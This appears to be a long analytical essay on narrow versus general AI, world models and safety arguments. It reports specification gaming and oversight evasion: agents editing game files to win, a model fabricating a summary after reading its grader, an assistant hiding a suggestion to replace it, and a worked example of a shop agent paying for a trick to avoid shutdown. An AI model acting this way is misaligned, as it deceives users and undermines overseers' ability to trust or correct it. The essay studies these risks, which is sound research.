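*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure with orbits to the network's design. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started training without information about which bins were neighbors. Liu and colleagues gave the network plain coordinates instead of bins and added noise during training so that it learned to cope with its own small errors. It then learned to fit an ellipse through a planet's earlier positions and continue the curve, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did.

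To get Newton's forces, they also had to limit how far back the network could look. With a short enough time step $\Delta t$, the latest two positions are enough to calculate the next one:

$$\vec r_{i+1}\approx 2\vec r_i-\vec r_{i-1}-\frac{GM\,\vec r_i}{|\vec r_i|^3}\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $GM$ is the strength of the sun's gravity. A network that could see only the most recent positions learned to use forces.

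Ellipses and forces predict an undisturbed orbit equally well, so the objective did not favor forces. Their predictions would differ if something knocked the planet off course. A network that uses forces could predict from the new positions at once, while one that fits a curve to the whole path would keep making errors because it included points from the old orbit. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent needs a causal model to handle this kind of change.

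The orbit result doesn't show that language models know only shallow rules, because the orbit network was tiny and had to answer only one kind of question about one kind of data. Predicting human writing draws on the same knowledge in many contexts. The effect of a shortage on prices, for example, matters in news reports, exam answers, novels and customer complaints, and a shortcut that works in one of these will often fail in another. But the orbit result does show that a low loss is poor evidence of how a model makes its predictions, and that a model with a low loss may fail on a different task.

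### A general model against a specialist

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares general and specialized systems on one narrow task, solving programming contest problems. OpenAI made a specialized system, o1-ioi, by training its general model o1 further on programming. People also designed a strategy for o1-ioi, which was to divide each problem into parts, write 10,000 programs for each part, group programs that gave the same outputs, and submit the most promising ones.

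On the contest website CodeForces, specialization raised the rating from 1673 to 2214. A newer general model, o3, reached 2724 without the hand-made strategy. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600 with the permitted 50 submissions per problem. On the same problems, o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o3 had learned some useful strategies on its own, such as writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of a faster one.

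The comparison favors o3 because it was a generation newer and had much more reinforcement learning. Specialization raised the rating by 541 points, but the next general model added another 510. A company that spends a year building a specialist therefore risks finishing just as a better general model comes out.

More recent results suggest that the best approach is to specialize a model that is already strong. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) tuned two of NVIDIA's Nemotron models for contests. They trained the smaller model, Nano, on 1.2 million worked solutions for three passes, then used reinforcement learning. They trained the larger model, Ultra, on about 478,000 solutions for only one pass. The table gives both models' single-attempt scores on the 2025 olympiad, along with the score of another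 general model, GLM 5.2.

| Model | Contest tuning by the researchers | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | None | 21.7% |
| Nano | Heavy | 48.5% |
| Ultra | None | 45.5% |
| Ultra | Light | 50.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | None | 66.0% |

Heavy tuning took Nano slightly past the untuned Ultra, which is about 18 times its size, but light tuning put Ultra ahead again. GLM 5.2 beat them both without any tuning by the researchers, though its developers had presumably trained it on plenty of code. For the 2026 olympiad, Ficek and colleagues prepared a version of Ultra that submitted ten programs at a time and used the scores to improve the next batch. It scored 535.4 out of 600 in a run outside the official rankings, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant.

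None of this shows that *broad knowledge* helps with contest problems. General models also benefit from more computing power and better training methods, and a contest problem is nearly as self-contained as a game of chess. A model's knowledge of tax law or poetry may contribute nothing to its programs, but the systems that program best come with that knowledge anyway.

Specialized systems remain most competitive where the task has its own kind of data or benefits from fast calculation. AlphaFold learned from measured protein structures, which prose describes poorly. In 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began daily use of an AI model trained on decades of weather records. In chess, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) estimates that the engine Stockfish 17, at one moderate setting, has an Elo rating of 3000. Magnus Carlsen,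 the top-rated human, was rated 2839 at the time. For games against general language models, *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) set an earlier version of Stockfish to a rating between 1320 and 2200. Under the Elo formula, which predicts results from rating differences, a player rated 3000 should take about 99% of the points from one rated 2200.

However, a general model can be used for a narrow task even if a specialized system performs better. It can run Stockfish or a weather model as a tool and pass on the result. The customer then uses a broad system, even though a narrow one does the hardest part.

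### Two ways to win at chess

Chess also shows that broad and narrow systems can pursue the same objective in very different ways. An engine like Stockfish pursues a win by choosing moves. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some language-model agents, told to beat a chess engine, tampered with the game itself instead of outplaying it.

*Winning at All Cost* (2025) describes such tampering in a simpler game, tic-tac-toe. Language models played an opponent whose program included a module for perfect play. Nobody can beat a perfect player at tic-tac-toe, so a model told to win could succeed only by breaking the rules. Most often, models that cheated edited the file that stored the board, removing the opponent's pieces, giving themselves an extra turn, or setting up a position one move from victory. Some rewrote the rules for deciding who had won, and some, especially OpenAI's o3-mini,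 tried to replace the opponent's program with a weaker one. When told not to lose, models often quit the game.

Doing any of this requires knowledge that the game is also a set of files, that a program reads those files to decide the winner, and that changing them changes the result. Stockfish's world model includes none of this because it covers only the board.

Stockfish and the language models differ in more than their world models, so the comparison is far from a controlled experiment. Stockfish can only choose moves, while the language models could edit files. Stockfish still wouldn't cheat if it could edit files, because nothing in the program connects a file with a won game. A language model without file access might know how to cheat but be unable to do it. Deliberate tampering therefore takes both knowledge and access, and training matters too, since some models with both kept playing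 by the rules.

### Knowing how the score is computed

The game files are one example of a more general problem. A system's score comes from a grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI, and the grader sees only some of what happened. Let $U$ be how well the system really does the task, $o$ what the grader sees, and $g(o)$ the score it gives. A system that maximizes its score chooses the action $a$ with the highest

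$$\mathbb{E}[g(o)\mid a],$$

which may not be the action with the highest $\mathbb{E}[U\mid a]$. Anything that affects what the grader sees or how it scores is then worth knowing, even if it has no effect on the task.

Suppose an AI has a 40% chance of solving a programming problem honestly. If it knows which tests the grader will run, it can write a program that only returns the expected answers, which passes 90% of the time. Knowing the tests raises its expected score from 0.4 to 0.9 but cuts the user's chance of getting a working program from 40% to zero. Good's theorem still holds for the score, but the user would have been better off if the AI hadn't known the tests.

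A system doesn't need a broad world model to exploit a bad score. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. Through trial and error, the program learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. But a system that already understands graders can work out a trick and use it on its first attempt, even on graders it didn't encounter in training.

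Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested for specification gaming in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In one, an AI had to summarize a set of articles, but one article's file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading program, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of the missing article.

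In other settings, it helps to understand people. Models acting as customer service agents had to send every customer a link for rating their work, and some left out the link more often when the customer was hostile. Models acting as email assistants had to decide which messages their user should read. Some were more likely to hide a colleague's suggestion to replace the email assistant than a similar suggestion about an assistant for the chat service Slack. In a sales job, a model could reach its quota only by recording sales that didn't count.

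Every leading model tested exploited the scoring at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. These models are well behind today's best, so their rates may not apply to current systems.

The researchers also compared four pairs of models, which separates knowledge from training better than the chess games do. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first more training in reasoning, mostly with reinforcement learning, so both had the same pretraining. The extra training increased the rate of exploiting the score by 32% to 170%. Averaged over models, the increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. So a broad world model doesn't by itself determine how often a system games its score. Some of the increase may reflect skill, though, because the models without the extra training sometimes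 couldn't get far enough in a complicated task to cheat.

Letting a model think for longer had a smaller effect. All six models tested at both high and low reasoning effort exploited the score more often at high effort, but for three of them the difference could have been chance. In the sales job, more thinking made the Claude models cheat less. Allowing models to decline an impossible task, or explicitly ruling out the trick in their instructions, helped more. Each measure made models exploit the score much less often, though neither stopped them completely. Instructions can rule out a trick only if their author has thought of it, which gets harder as the system comes to have more information about the grader than the author does.

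## Which safety arguments confuse narrow goals with narrow knowledge?

We can infer little about the breadth of a system's knowledge from the breadth of its goal. An AI system told only to win at tic-tac-toe may know how to rewrite the game's files. An agent that can pursue thousands of goals in a grid may know nothing outside that grid. Safety arguments still infer one from the other, usually in passing. Some of these inferences make a system look safer than it is and others make it look more dangerous, but most contain a point worth keeping.

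### "The goal is narrow, so the system won't think about people or power"

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* comes close to this argument in a list of reasons why future AI might mostly lack an understanding of power. Drawing on an unpublished document by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, Carlsmith observes that tasks such as translating languages and classifying proteins didn't seem to require such an understanding in 2021, and that highly specialized systems may need it less. He doesn't conclude that a narrow goal keeps a system ignorant of people. That conclusion would require two premises, that the goal names only one quantity and that a system models only what its goal names.

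The second premise fails because a quantity can depend on things that its name leaves out, as a shop's profit does.

Carlsmith calls the kind of knowledge at issue *strategic awareness*. A system has it if it makes plans using models "broad, informed, and sophisticated enough" to represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the world. Roughly, such a system could answer questions like "What would happen if I had more computing power?" or "What would happen if I tried to stop people from turning me off?" about as well as a person could. A language model that can describe a coup in detail but only continues text doesn't qualify, because it doesn't use that knowledge to make plans.

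AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top professionals at Go, makes plans using models that cover only the board. It can't consider what would happen if someone unplugged it, because its models don't represent a plug. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars also have narrow models. As he understands them, they combine map-like route planning with short-term predictions of traffic, though he says he hasn't investigated this.

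He gives three reasons to expect strategic awareness anyway, even if developers have modest aims. One is that it's useful, especially when a system has to find its own way to an outcome and gets few chances to practise. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a 2024 report by researchers at MIRI, uses the example of baking a cake to explain why. We can tell someone how to bake it step by step, or just ask for a cake and let them work out the steps. Nobody can list the steps for curing cancer, so we can only describe the result, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and otherwise leaves the patient unharmed. The system then has to work out the steps itself and deal with obstacles that nobody foresaw, like a missing skill, a disputed experiment or a lost resource.

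That argument concerns projects as large as the Manhattan Project. It is weaker for a system that handles one step of such a project, as in Drexler's picture of medical research, because other people or systems then deal with most of the surprises.

Another reason is that the cheapest methods of building AI may produce strategic awareness whether or not the buyer wants it. Carlsmith compares this to furniture. If people pay well for tables, and the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants a fire. A shopkeeper may not care whether an AI agent understands power, but the agent may learn about it anyway, because language models are trained on text full of accounts of people gaining and losing it.

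Strategic awareness might also be a by-product of sophistication. A system that developers optimize hard for another job, such as predicting text, might start making plans internally without the developers noticing. A system might also infer something important from data that look harmless, as when a program given only staff rotas and door records works out when nobody is watching the computers.

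Carlsmith put the most weight on usefulness, and wrote that he would take substantial comfort from learning that systems with these properties weren't uniquely useful. For the systems of 2026, cheap methods of building them seem at least as important, since an agent built on a language model has the knowledge even if that knowledge adds nothing to profits. Usefulness still affects whether the agent uses that knowledge to plan, as the agents in the vending tests did when they lied to suppliers.

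We can repair the argument by looking at the task and the training instead of the goal. If success doesn't depend on people or power, and the system has learned only from data about the task, it probably won't plan with a model of either. AlphaGo meets both conditions, and more tasks may meet them than we would guess. Carlsmith notes that one might have expected driving to require a big-picture understanding of what is going on, and squirrels bury nuts for the winter, presumably without thinking much about winter.

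### "The system knows a great deal, so it will have wide ambitions"

One safety argument assumes that a system has a detailed model of the world, and that any system with such a model will try to control as much of the world as it understands. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer makes this inference tempting because it has both vast knowledge and a goal that covers the universe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, comes close to making this inference in a passage that Carlsmith quotes. He suggests that planning toward outcomes may be a "default outcome of optimizing anything hard enough". His example is natural selection, which doesn't plan but optimized so hard for reproduction that it eventually produced humans, who do. He is writing about hard optimization rather than knowledge, but modern AI models get their knowledge from hard optimization, so it is easy to move from his suggestion to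 the inference.

The evolution example is weaker than it looks because natural selection acted on everything an organism did over its whole life, and organisms that planned well often left more descendants. Training can reward a much narrower range of behavior.

Drexler's example is translation, in which a system takes in one string of characters and returns another. Doing this as well as a person takes knowledge of human motives, cultural references, sport and technical subjects, and developers have strong incentives to keep adding more. Drexler imagines systems with specialized parts for different subjects. The part that translates chemistry textbooks would benefit from access to the mathematics part, and translating a history of chemistry would require both chemistry and history, so developers would have little reason to separate the subjects. Even with all this knowledge, the system's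 only task is translation. Nobody has to write a formal definition of translation to keep the system on that task, because the training examples, the scoring and the limits on computing already define it.

However, how a system uses broad knowledge depends on how it is scored. Suppose a translator works between a buyer and a seller, and the buyer says something insulting. If the translator is scored on accuracy, knowing a lot about people helps it find an equally rude phrase. If it is scored on whether the two sides sign a contract, the same knowledge helps it leave out the insult or exaggerate the buyer's last offer. The translator turns one string into another in both cases, but the task is bounded only if nothing that happens after it returns the text affects its score.

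Drexler's own exception is unconstrained profit maximization, where he considers the same knowledge dangerous. The MIRI researchers' report helps to explain the difference. It describes a pure outcome goal as one where, once we know how things turned out, knowing what the system did tells us nothing more about whether it succeeded:

$$P(\text{success}\mid\text{outcome},\text{actions})=P(\text{success}\mid\text{outcome}).$$

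If an agent's only goal is profit, with no constraints, a dollar counts the same whether it came from a sale or a fraud. If the agent's actions are limited, its score also depends on how it made the money. For example, if borrowing is forbidden, two agents with the same bank balance can get different scores because one of them borrowed.

Limits on duration matter too. Suppose a shop's agent makes $50 a day, and the owner is about to switch it off. For $20, the agent can try a trick that has a 10% chance of keeping it running for another 30 days. If all future profit counts, the trick is worth

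$$0.1\times 30\times\$50-\$20=\$130.$$

If the agent's task ends today, the trick earns nothing and loses $20. The agent knows exactly as much in both cases.

A deadline doesn't remove the problem completely. If the owner wants to switch the agent off two days before its deadline, a 90% chance of success still makes the trick worth $70. The owner therefore also needs to limit what the agent can do and which effects it may have. In a 2023 review of his report, Drexler wrote that when a score includes penalties for using resources and for effects outside the task, stronger optimization tends to reduce unintended consequences. But this works only for effects that someone can measure.

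Drexler wrote that review to see how his ideas had held up against language models. He had expected specialized services to come from specialized systems, but a single general model turned out to provide many of them. He thought the models supported his point about translation because they combined broad knowledge with a focus, though an imperfect one, on the task they were given. He was less comfortable with how easily a prompt could change the task. The same model could play an agent with modest goals or propose a plan for world conquest. He also thought people would probably build general agents, although he still saw no good reason to prefer them.

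One reader argued that a collection of services might do all the productive work in an economy, but someone who just wants more money would still pay a great deal for an agent that earns it in any way it can, with hardly any supervision. If so, there will be strong demand for the kind of system that Drexler treated as an exception.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, want to keep an AI's broad knowledge and remove its goals. Their proposed *Scientist AI* has a world model that generates theories to explain its data, and an "inference machine" that uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. They argue that an AI would need intelligence, goals and a range of possible actions to escape human control in the ways they fear. A Scientist AI would have plenty of intelligence but no goals, and its only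 action would be to report probabilities.

By a goal they mean a preference for one outcome over another, which can enter through a small change in training. Suppose a system estimates the chance that a dam will fail, and the evidence supports a probability of $p$. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the system's best answer is $p$. If its developers count failures twice as heavily, its best answer becomes

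$$q=\frac{2p}{1+p},$$

so it should report 46% when the evidence supports 30%. The answer now reflects what the developers care about as well as what the evidence shows.

Even an accurate forecast can influence events, for example by swaying an election. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence.

When Bengio and colleagues wrote about the Scientist AI, researchers had tried the necessary methods only on small problems in particular subjects, so the full design was a long way off. Bengio and colleagues also explain that a user could build an agent from it by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carrying out each answer, and feeding the results back in. The Scientist AI would still only report probabilities, but together with the user's loop it would form an agent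 with a very broad world model.

Knowledge doesn't create ambition, but someone who wants an ambitious, well-informed agent has less to add to a system that already knows a great deal. A better argument would be that a prompt and a loop could make such a system dangerous. How dangerous it becomes depends on who can write the prompt and what the loop allows the system to do.

### "The system knows little, so it is safe"

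Bengio and colleagues also make a careful version of this argument. They suggest that people might safely use narrow agents, such as self-driving cars, if the agents' limited abilities make the risk of losing control small enough. They add that some risk remains and that narrow systems could collude. The pricing programs learned to collude with only a small table of estimates. The careless version of the argument assumes that a system has to understand people or power to do serious harm.

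A system with narrow knowledge can still be dangerous because of who uses it or what it controls. A model that knows only chemistry could help a malicious user, who supplies the intention, look for poisons. A single bug in a program that balances a country's power grid could cause a blackout.

A narrow system can also stumble on a harmful way to raise its score, as the boat-racing program did in the lagoon. Suppose a police department asks a program to adjust its online reporting form so that reported crime falls. There are 1,000 crimes a month, and victims report 40% of them. The program happens to try a longer form, and victims now report only 30%. Reports fall from 400 to 300 a month, although the amount of crime hasn't changed. A survey of victims would expose the problem, and a program this narrow can't foresee the survey or interfere with it.

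Two alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Richard Ngo, disagreed about how far such harms could go. Christiano described a slow catastrophe in which human reasoning loses influence to "new forms of reasoning honed by trial-and-error", until powerful systems with easily measured goals control society's direction. Ngo took this to be about narrow systems and doubted that they could cause such a catastrophe. He pointed out that to keep reported crime low for years, an AI would have to stop surveys from revealing the truth and overcome people's objections. That takes reasoning roughly as broad as a person's, and an AI capable of it would fall under the more familiar worry about general agents with the wrong goals.

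Christiano replied that he hadn't said anything about narrowness. The goals in his scenario were easy to measure, but the systems pursuing them understood the world in detail. His phrase about trial and error referred to people, who would choose systems by their results without understanding how the systems worked. Ngo had mistaken a claim about simple goals for a claim about simple systems, and Christiano's wording had made that mistake easy.

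Ngo became more sympathetic to the argument after this, but he and Christiano still disagreed about what systems would learn from training. A system trained to follow instructions might learn to do what people ask, or to do whatever they would rate highly. Ngo thought the first was more natural, because early in training a system receives instructions but may not have learned that ratings exist. He also expected thousands of researchers to study powerful systems after their release and catch problems that training scores had missed. Christiano expected developers to find ways to train systems to do well in those studies too.

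Ngo and Christiano came closer to agreeing about systems that understand very little. Ngo suggested that Facebook's news feed steers society toward political polarization, though only weakly and without being an agent. Christiano compared this to a toaster steering the world toward more toast. The feed's effect depends on a chance connection between what it promotes and what divides people, so a better feed wouldn't necessarily divide them more.

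Carlsmith makes a related point that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to avoid the people cleaning it. Similarly, a system that doesn't seek power can do a lot of harm with the power it already has, but it won't try to keep that power when people intervene. This suggests a more defensible argument, that a system that knows little about people or power is unlikely to outmaneuver anyone who tries to stop it. That is useful to know about a news feed, but less reassuring about a program that controls weapons, which could do terrible damage before anyone had time to intervene.

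### "The product does one thing, so it is narrow AI"

Proposals to restrict advanced AI usually exempt useful, specialized systems, so someone has to decide which systems qualify. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for MIRI that would ban superintelligence but allow "safe and beneficial narrow AI models". The draft defines superintelligence by ability, as any AI with enough superhuman skill to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, whether or not it would want to. The draft's list of 20 definitions doesn't include narrow AI.

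In practice, the draft treaty mostly limits training by the amount of computation used, because nobody can reliably predict what an AI will be able to do before training it. Developers could train a model with up to $10^{22}$ operations without approval, which takes 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a week. The treaty would require approval for training that uses between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations and prohibit anything above that. Reaching the upper limit would take the same chips about two years.

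The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor measure of how broad its knowledge is. Training a model on protein structures and training one on internet text might each take $10^{23}$ operations, but only the second model could discuss elections.

The draft's exceptions depend on what a system is for. An international technical body could allow larger training runs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. Someone applying these exceptions could assume that a system sold for one purpose has only the knowledge and abilities that purpose requires. But as written, the medical exception could cover both a model of protein shapes and a language model trained on text about medicine and many other subjects that its developer sells only to hospitals.

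Inspectors could tell a system with narrow knowledge from one that only has a narrow goal. Developers who need approval must show the technical body their training code and data. The body can also ask for copies of the model during training, and pause the work if the model shows worrying abilities. But the draft has no rule for what inspectors should find before they accept that a system is narrow. Scher and colleagues offer the text as a starting point and leave many details to later annexes, so negotiators could add such a rule.

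The draft would also let people keep using models trained before it took effect, however broad, but would limit further training to $10^{23}$ operations. A general model that already runs a single-purpose product could keep running it. The draft's main aim is to stop AI from becoming more capable.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes preventing the development of AI that is smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose, and encouraging powerful, trustworthy AI tools instead. Because this proposal classifies systems by their abilities and autonomy, it doesn't mistake a general system for a narrow one when someone sells it for one purpose. But if an AI must have all three properties to be off limits, a tool can know almost anything as long as it isn't autonomous. A user could then make it autonomous with a loop like the one that turns a Scientist AI into an agent. Carlsmith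 points out that even a system that only provides information might plan what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

Neither proposal tests a system's goal, and that seems right, because a harmless goal doesn't make a capable system harmless. Both care about abilities, but neither sets a direct test of knowledge. A good case for exempting a product would have to look at the system inside it. The developer would show that the system had learned only from data about its task, that it did badly at unrelated tasks, and that it couldn't act outside its job. Bengio and colleagues describe narrow agents in much this way, with limited training data and actions confined to a specialized area, such as driving a car. They also allow for narrow systems made by distilling a general model, meaning that developers train a smaller model on the general one's outputs. Inspectors would then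 have to check how much of the general model's knowledge came along. (The next section looks at designs that withhold knowledge.)

### Questions to ask of any system

We can replace the question of whether a system is narrow with four others: what its score depends on, what it can predict, whether it uses those predictions to plan, and what it can affect.

| System | What its score depends on | What it can predict | Does it plan? | What it can affect |
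|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Winning at Go | Positions on the board | Yes | Its next move |
| Translation system | The quality of the translation | Potentially anything people write about | It doesn't seem to need to | The text it returns |
| Scientist AI | The accuracy of its probabilities | Whatever its theories cover | Not by design | What people decide after reading its answers |
| Shop agent built on a language model | The bank balance | Customers, suppliers, rivals and much of the law | Yes | Prices, stock and anyone it can email |

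AlphaGo and the shop agent have equally simple scores, and both plan, but only the shop agent can make plans about people. The translation system may know as much as the shop agent, and the two could even be the same language model with different instructions. A developer who changes the instructions or adds a tool therefore has to ask the questions again.

Whether a system counts as narrow also depends on where we draw its boundary. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's long-term planning with several AI systems. One generates plans, another predicts how each plan would affect earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides it into tasks for further systems. None of them needs to have the goal of increasing the company's earnings, and an inspector who examined them one at a time might call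 each one narrow. But together they plan for the whole company, and they can use any information that each of them has about its customers, rivals and regulators.

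## Can a world model be kept narrow on purpose?

Developers might be able to keep a system ignorant of certain subjects, though giving it a narrow goal won't do this. A system that had never learned about people would have trouble deceiving them, even if its goal were badly wrong. Researchers have proposed several ways to build such a system, and recent experiments have measured how well developers can keep a model from learning a subject.

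### Choosing what a system learns

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, distinguishes the ability to learn from what a system has learned. A baby, for example, can learn any language before it knows a word of one. Drexler imagines that developers have an AI that can write better AIs, though nobody understands how it works inside. They ask it for the most compact program that can still learn whatever they teach it. (MDL stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest complete description of something.) Vocabulary, history and most of biology take up a lot of space and are easy to teach later, so the compact program would leave them out. It also couldn't work all of this out for itself, because some facts, such as which languages people speak, can't be deduced from mathematics.

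The developers then teach different subjects to copies of this nearly empty learner and record what they teach each one. A copy that designs aircraft would learn about heat and airflow but not about politics. Its jobs might still contain clues about the outside world, so the developers could restart it from the same saved state before each job to keep it from accumulating them. They could also compress the trained copy into a version that does its job but can't learn anything more. To serve customers, they would link several specialists. Some would discuss a customer's wishes and turn them into physical specifications, while others would design and test parts without seeing the conversation. Drexler warns that safe parts can still form a dangerous system, like the automated planning department in Carlsmith's example.

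*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a simpler plan called STEM AI. Developers train a model only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it isn't modeling anything else. Such a model should be much worse at deceiving people than one trained on data about them. It could still bring enormous economic benefits by solving problems like protein folding, and perhaps help to cure major diseases.

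Ordinary scientific papers would be poor training material for an AI meant to have a narrow world model, because they mention the wider world and reveal a lot about the people who wrote them. In *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*, MIRI considers a plan in which a weak AI first rewrites medical papers as bare facts in a special-purpose language. For example, "We stopped the trial when our funding ran out, but blood pressure had already fallen by 8 points" might become "drug X: blood pressure −8". Developers would train a second AI on the rewritten facts, make it more capable step by step, and abandon the plan at the first warning sign of the kind Claude 3 Opus already showed in 2024.

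MIRI thinks this might produce cures for cancer before any warning sign appeared, but it doesn't recommend trying. It expects that most ways of running such a project would kill everyone if the project built powerful AI. It knows of at most about ten people it would trust to run one, and would rather stop frontier AI development altogether.

### What ignorance of people would protect

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argue that an AI's work is easier to check if the AI knows nothing about the people checking it. Suppose a city asks an AI to design a transit system, and engineers review the result. Let $g$ be the share of the AI's designs that are good, and $f$ the chance that the engineers approve a bad one. If they approve every good design, then

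$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{approved})=\frac{g}{g+(1-g)f}.$$

If half the designs are good, and the engineers approve all of those and one bad design in five, an approved design has an 83% chance of being good. An AI that has learned what impresses engineers might win approval for nine bad designs in ten, which lowers the figure to 53%, barely better than the 50% chance for a design picked at random. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such an AI to a student who prepares for an exam by studying old exams instead of the subject.

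The example keeps $g$ fixed, but an AI that understands people might also produce more good designs, because it would know what passengers want. Ignorance of people also doesn't guarantee an honest review, because engineers who keep adjusting the AI until they like its designs may end up with one whose mistakes they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, since it acts only when the engineers change something rather than throughout the AI's own search for a design.

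A model of people also makes some bugs worse. Suppose a programming error makes an AI pursue the opposite of its goal. An AI meant to solve abstract puzzles might leave them unsolved, but one meant to give people what they want could use its model of them to make them miserable.

Garrabrant later put more weight on a different reason. Someone inspecting an AI's internal workings might learn to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but would find it much harder to tell whether the AI is thinking about people to help them or to manipulate them. A ban on all thoughts about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

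### Clues in the task, and in the marking

Even a technical task reveals something about whoever set it. Passenger numbers for a transit system show that people travel in the morning and mostly stay put at night. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that abstract puzzles also contain information about the people who wrote them. Drexler proposes restarting the system, which stops it from combining clues from separate jobs but doesn't help if a single job reveals too much. He acknowledges that what a system can infer from everyday facts may be "extraordinarily hard to judge".

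It is also hard to tell an AI what we want if it knows nothing about people. If we ask for the fastest possible trains, it might design trains that brake hard enough to break passengers' bones. Engineers could set a limit on braking, but they would have to think of every such limit in advance. Kumar and Garrabrant answer that people, or other systems without human models, would first have to turn each useful job into a precisely defined problem. Insilico's researchers did this for the program that designed rentosertib, but nobody knows how to do it for most jobs.

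Hubinger also points out that STEM AI can't help make other AI systems safe, because that requires modeling people and what they want. It might speed up the development of dangerous AI without making that AI any safer. Developers could steer it toward work that might help with safety, such as simulating a human brain, but Hubinger is unsure whether this would be possible or useful. A STEM AI might also build another model that represents the outside world, so inspecting only the original wouldn't be enough.

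Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, has debated these ideas with Garrabrant, and the two agreed that human oversight teaches a system about people. If we mark only an AI's results, such as whether a simulated bridge stays up, the AI learns little about us. If we also mark its reasoning, it learns which arguments convince us and which steps make us suspicious. But an AI whose reasoning nobody marks may reach good results by methods we wouldn't understand or approve of. Shah thinks giving up this oversight may reduce safety overall. He would still rather see AI working on physics and engineering than on sales and marketing.

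Shah also expects a system's ignorance of people to protect us less as systems improve. A system slightly smarter than people might be unable to trick them without studying them first. A vastly smarter one that wanted more resources could start studying people and catch up quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such systems forever. He wanted researchers to investigate both approaches because they carry different risks and he wasn't satisfied with either.

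### Shadows of a larger world

MIRI doesn't expect even its rewritten papers to keep an AI narrow indefinitely. It says "the facts in medicine are shadows cast by a larger world", and that an AI can't keep getting better at medicine without starting to reason about that world. This is true only if medical facts contain information about the world outside medicine and a skilled enough AI uses that information.

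Medical data contains information about how people think and behave. Patients often feel better after taking a placebo, and many stop taking a real drug if it upsets their stomach. An AI that predicts the results of drug trials has to account for what patients expect and what they will tolerate, so even purely medical data gives it the beginnings of a model of people. A list of how tightly molecules bind to proteins reveals far less about people. Some facts leave no trace in the data, so no AI, however capable, could work out the name of a hospital's director from blood pressure readings.

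It is harder to test whether skill makes an AI look beyond its subject. MIRI doesn't specify how skilled the AI would have to be, so no existing system could disprove the claim. But if the effect were already strong, larger science models should be catching up on material their developers withheld.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough check of MIRI's claim, although the researchers weren't testing it. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. Some models saw all the data, and others saw all of it except the viral proteins. The researchers then had the models predict how mutations affect proteins, and measured how well the predictions correlated with laboratory results.

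For viral proteins, going from the smallest model to the largest raised the correlation by 0.196 when the training data included viral proteins and by 0.071 when they were filtered out. For all other proteins, both kinds of model improved equally. The filtered models therefore learned something about viral proteins without training on any, presumably because all proteins obey the same chemistry. But they improved only about a third as much, so the gap widened as the models grew. Getting from other proteins to viral proteins is a far smaller step than getting from proteins to people, so models like these are very unlikely to deduce that hospitals exist. Nothing suggests that AlphaFold reasons about anything but proteins, either.

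These results make it hard to believe that narrowness fails early. They are much weaker evidence about the AI that MIRI has in mind, which would reason through unsolved medical problems and would need fairly general abilities to predict and plan. Each time developers made such an AI more capable, they could check whether it was still narrow by testing it on subjects they had left out. They could start with the subjects that MIRI lists as making an AI dangerous sooner, which include programming, AI research, game theory and human psychology.

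### Taking hazardous biology out

Most developers want a general language model with a few things missing, rather than a model that knows only one science. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the training data could keep such a model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, they searched the training text for suspicious terms. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the data for the final stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

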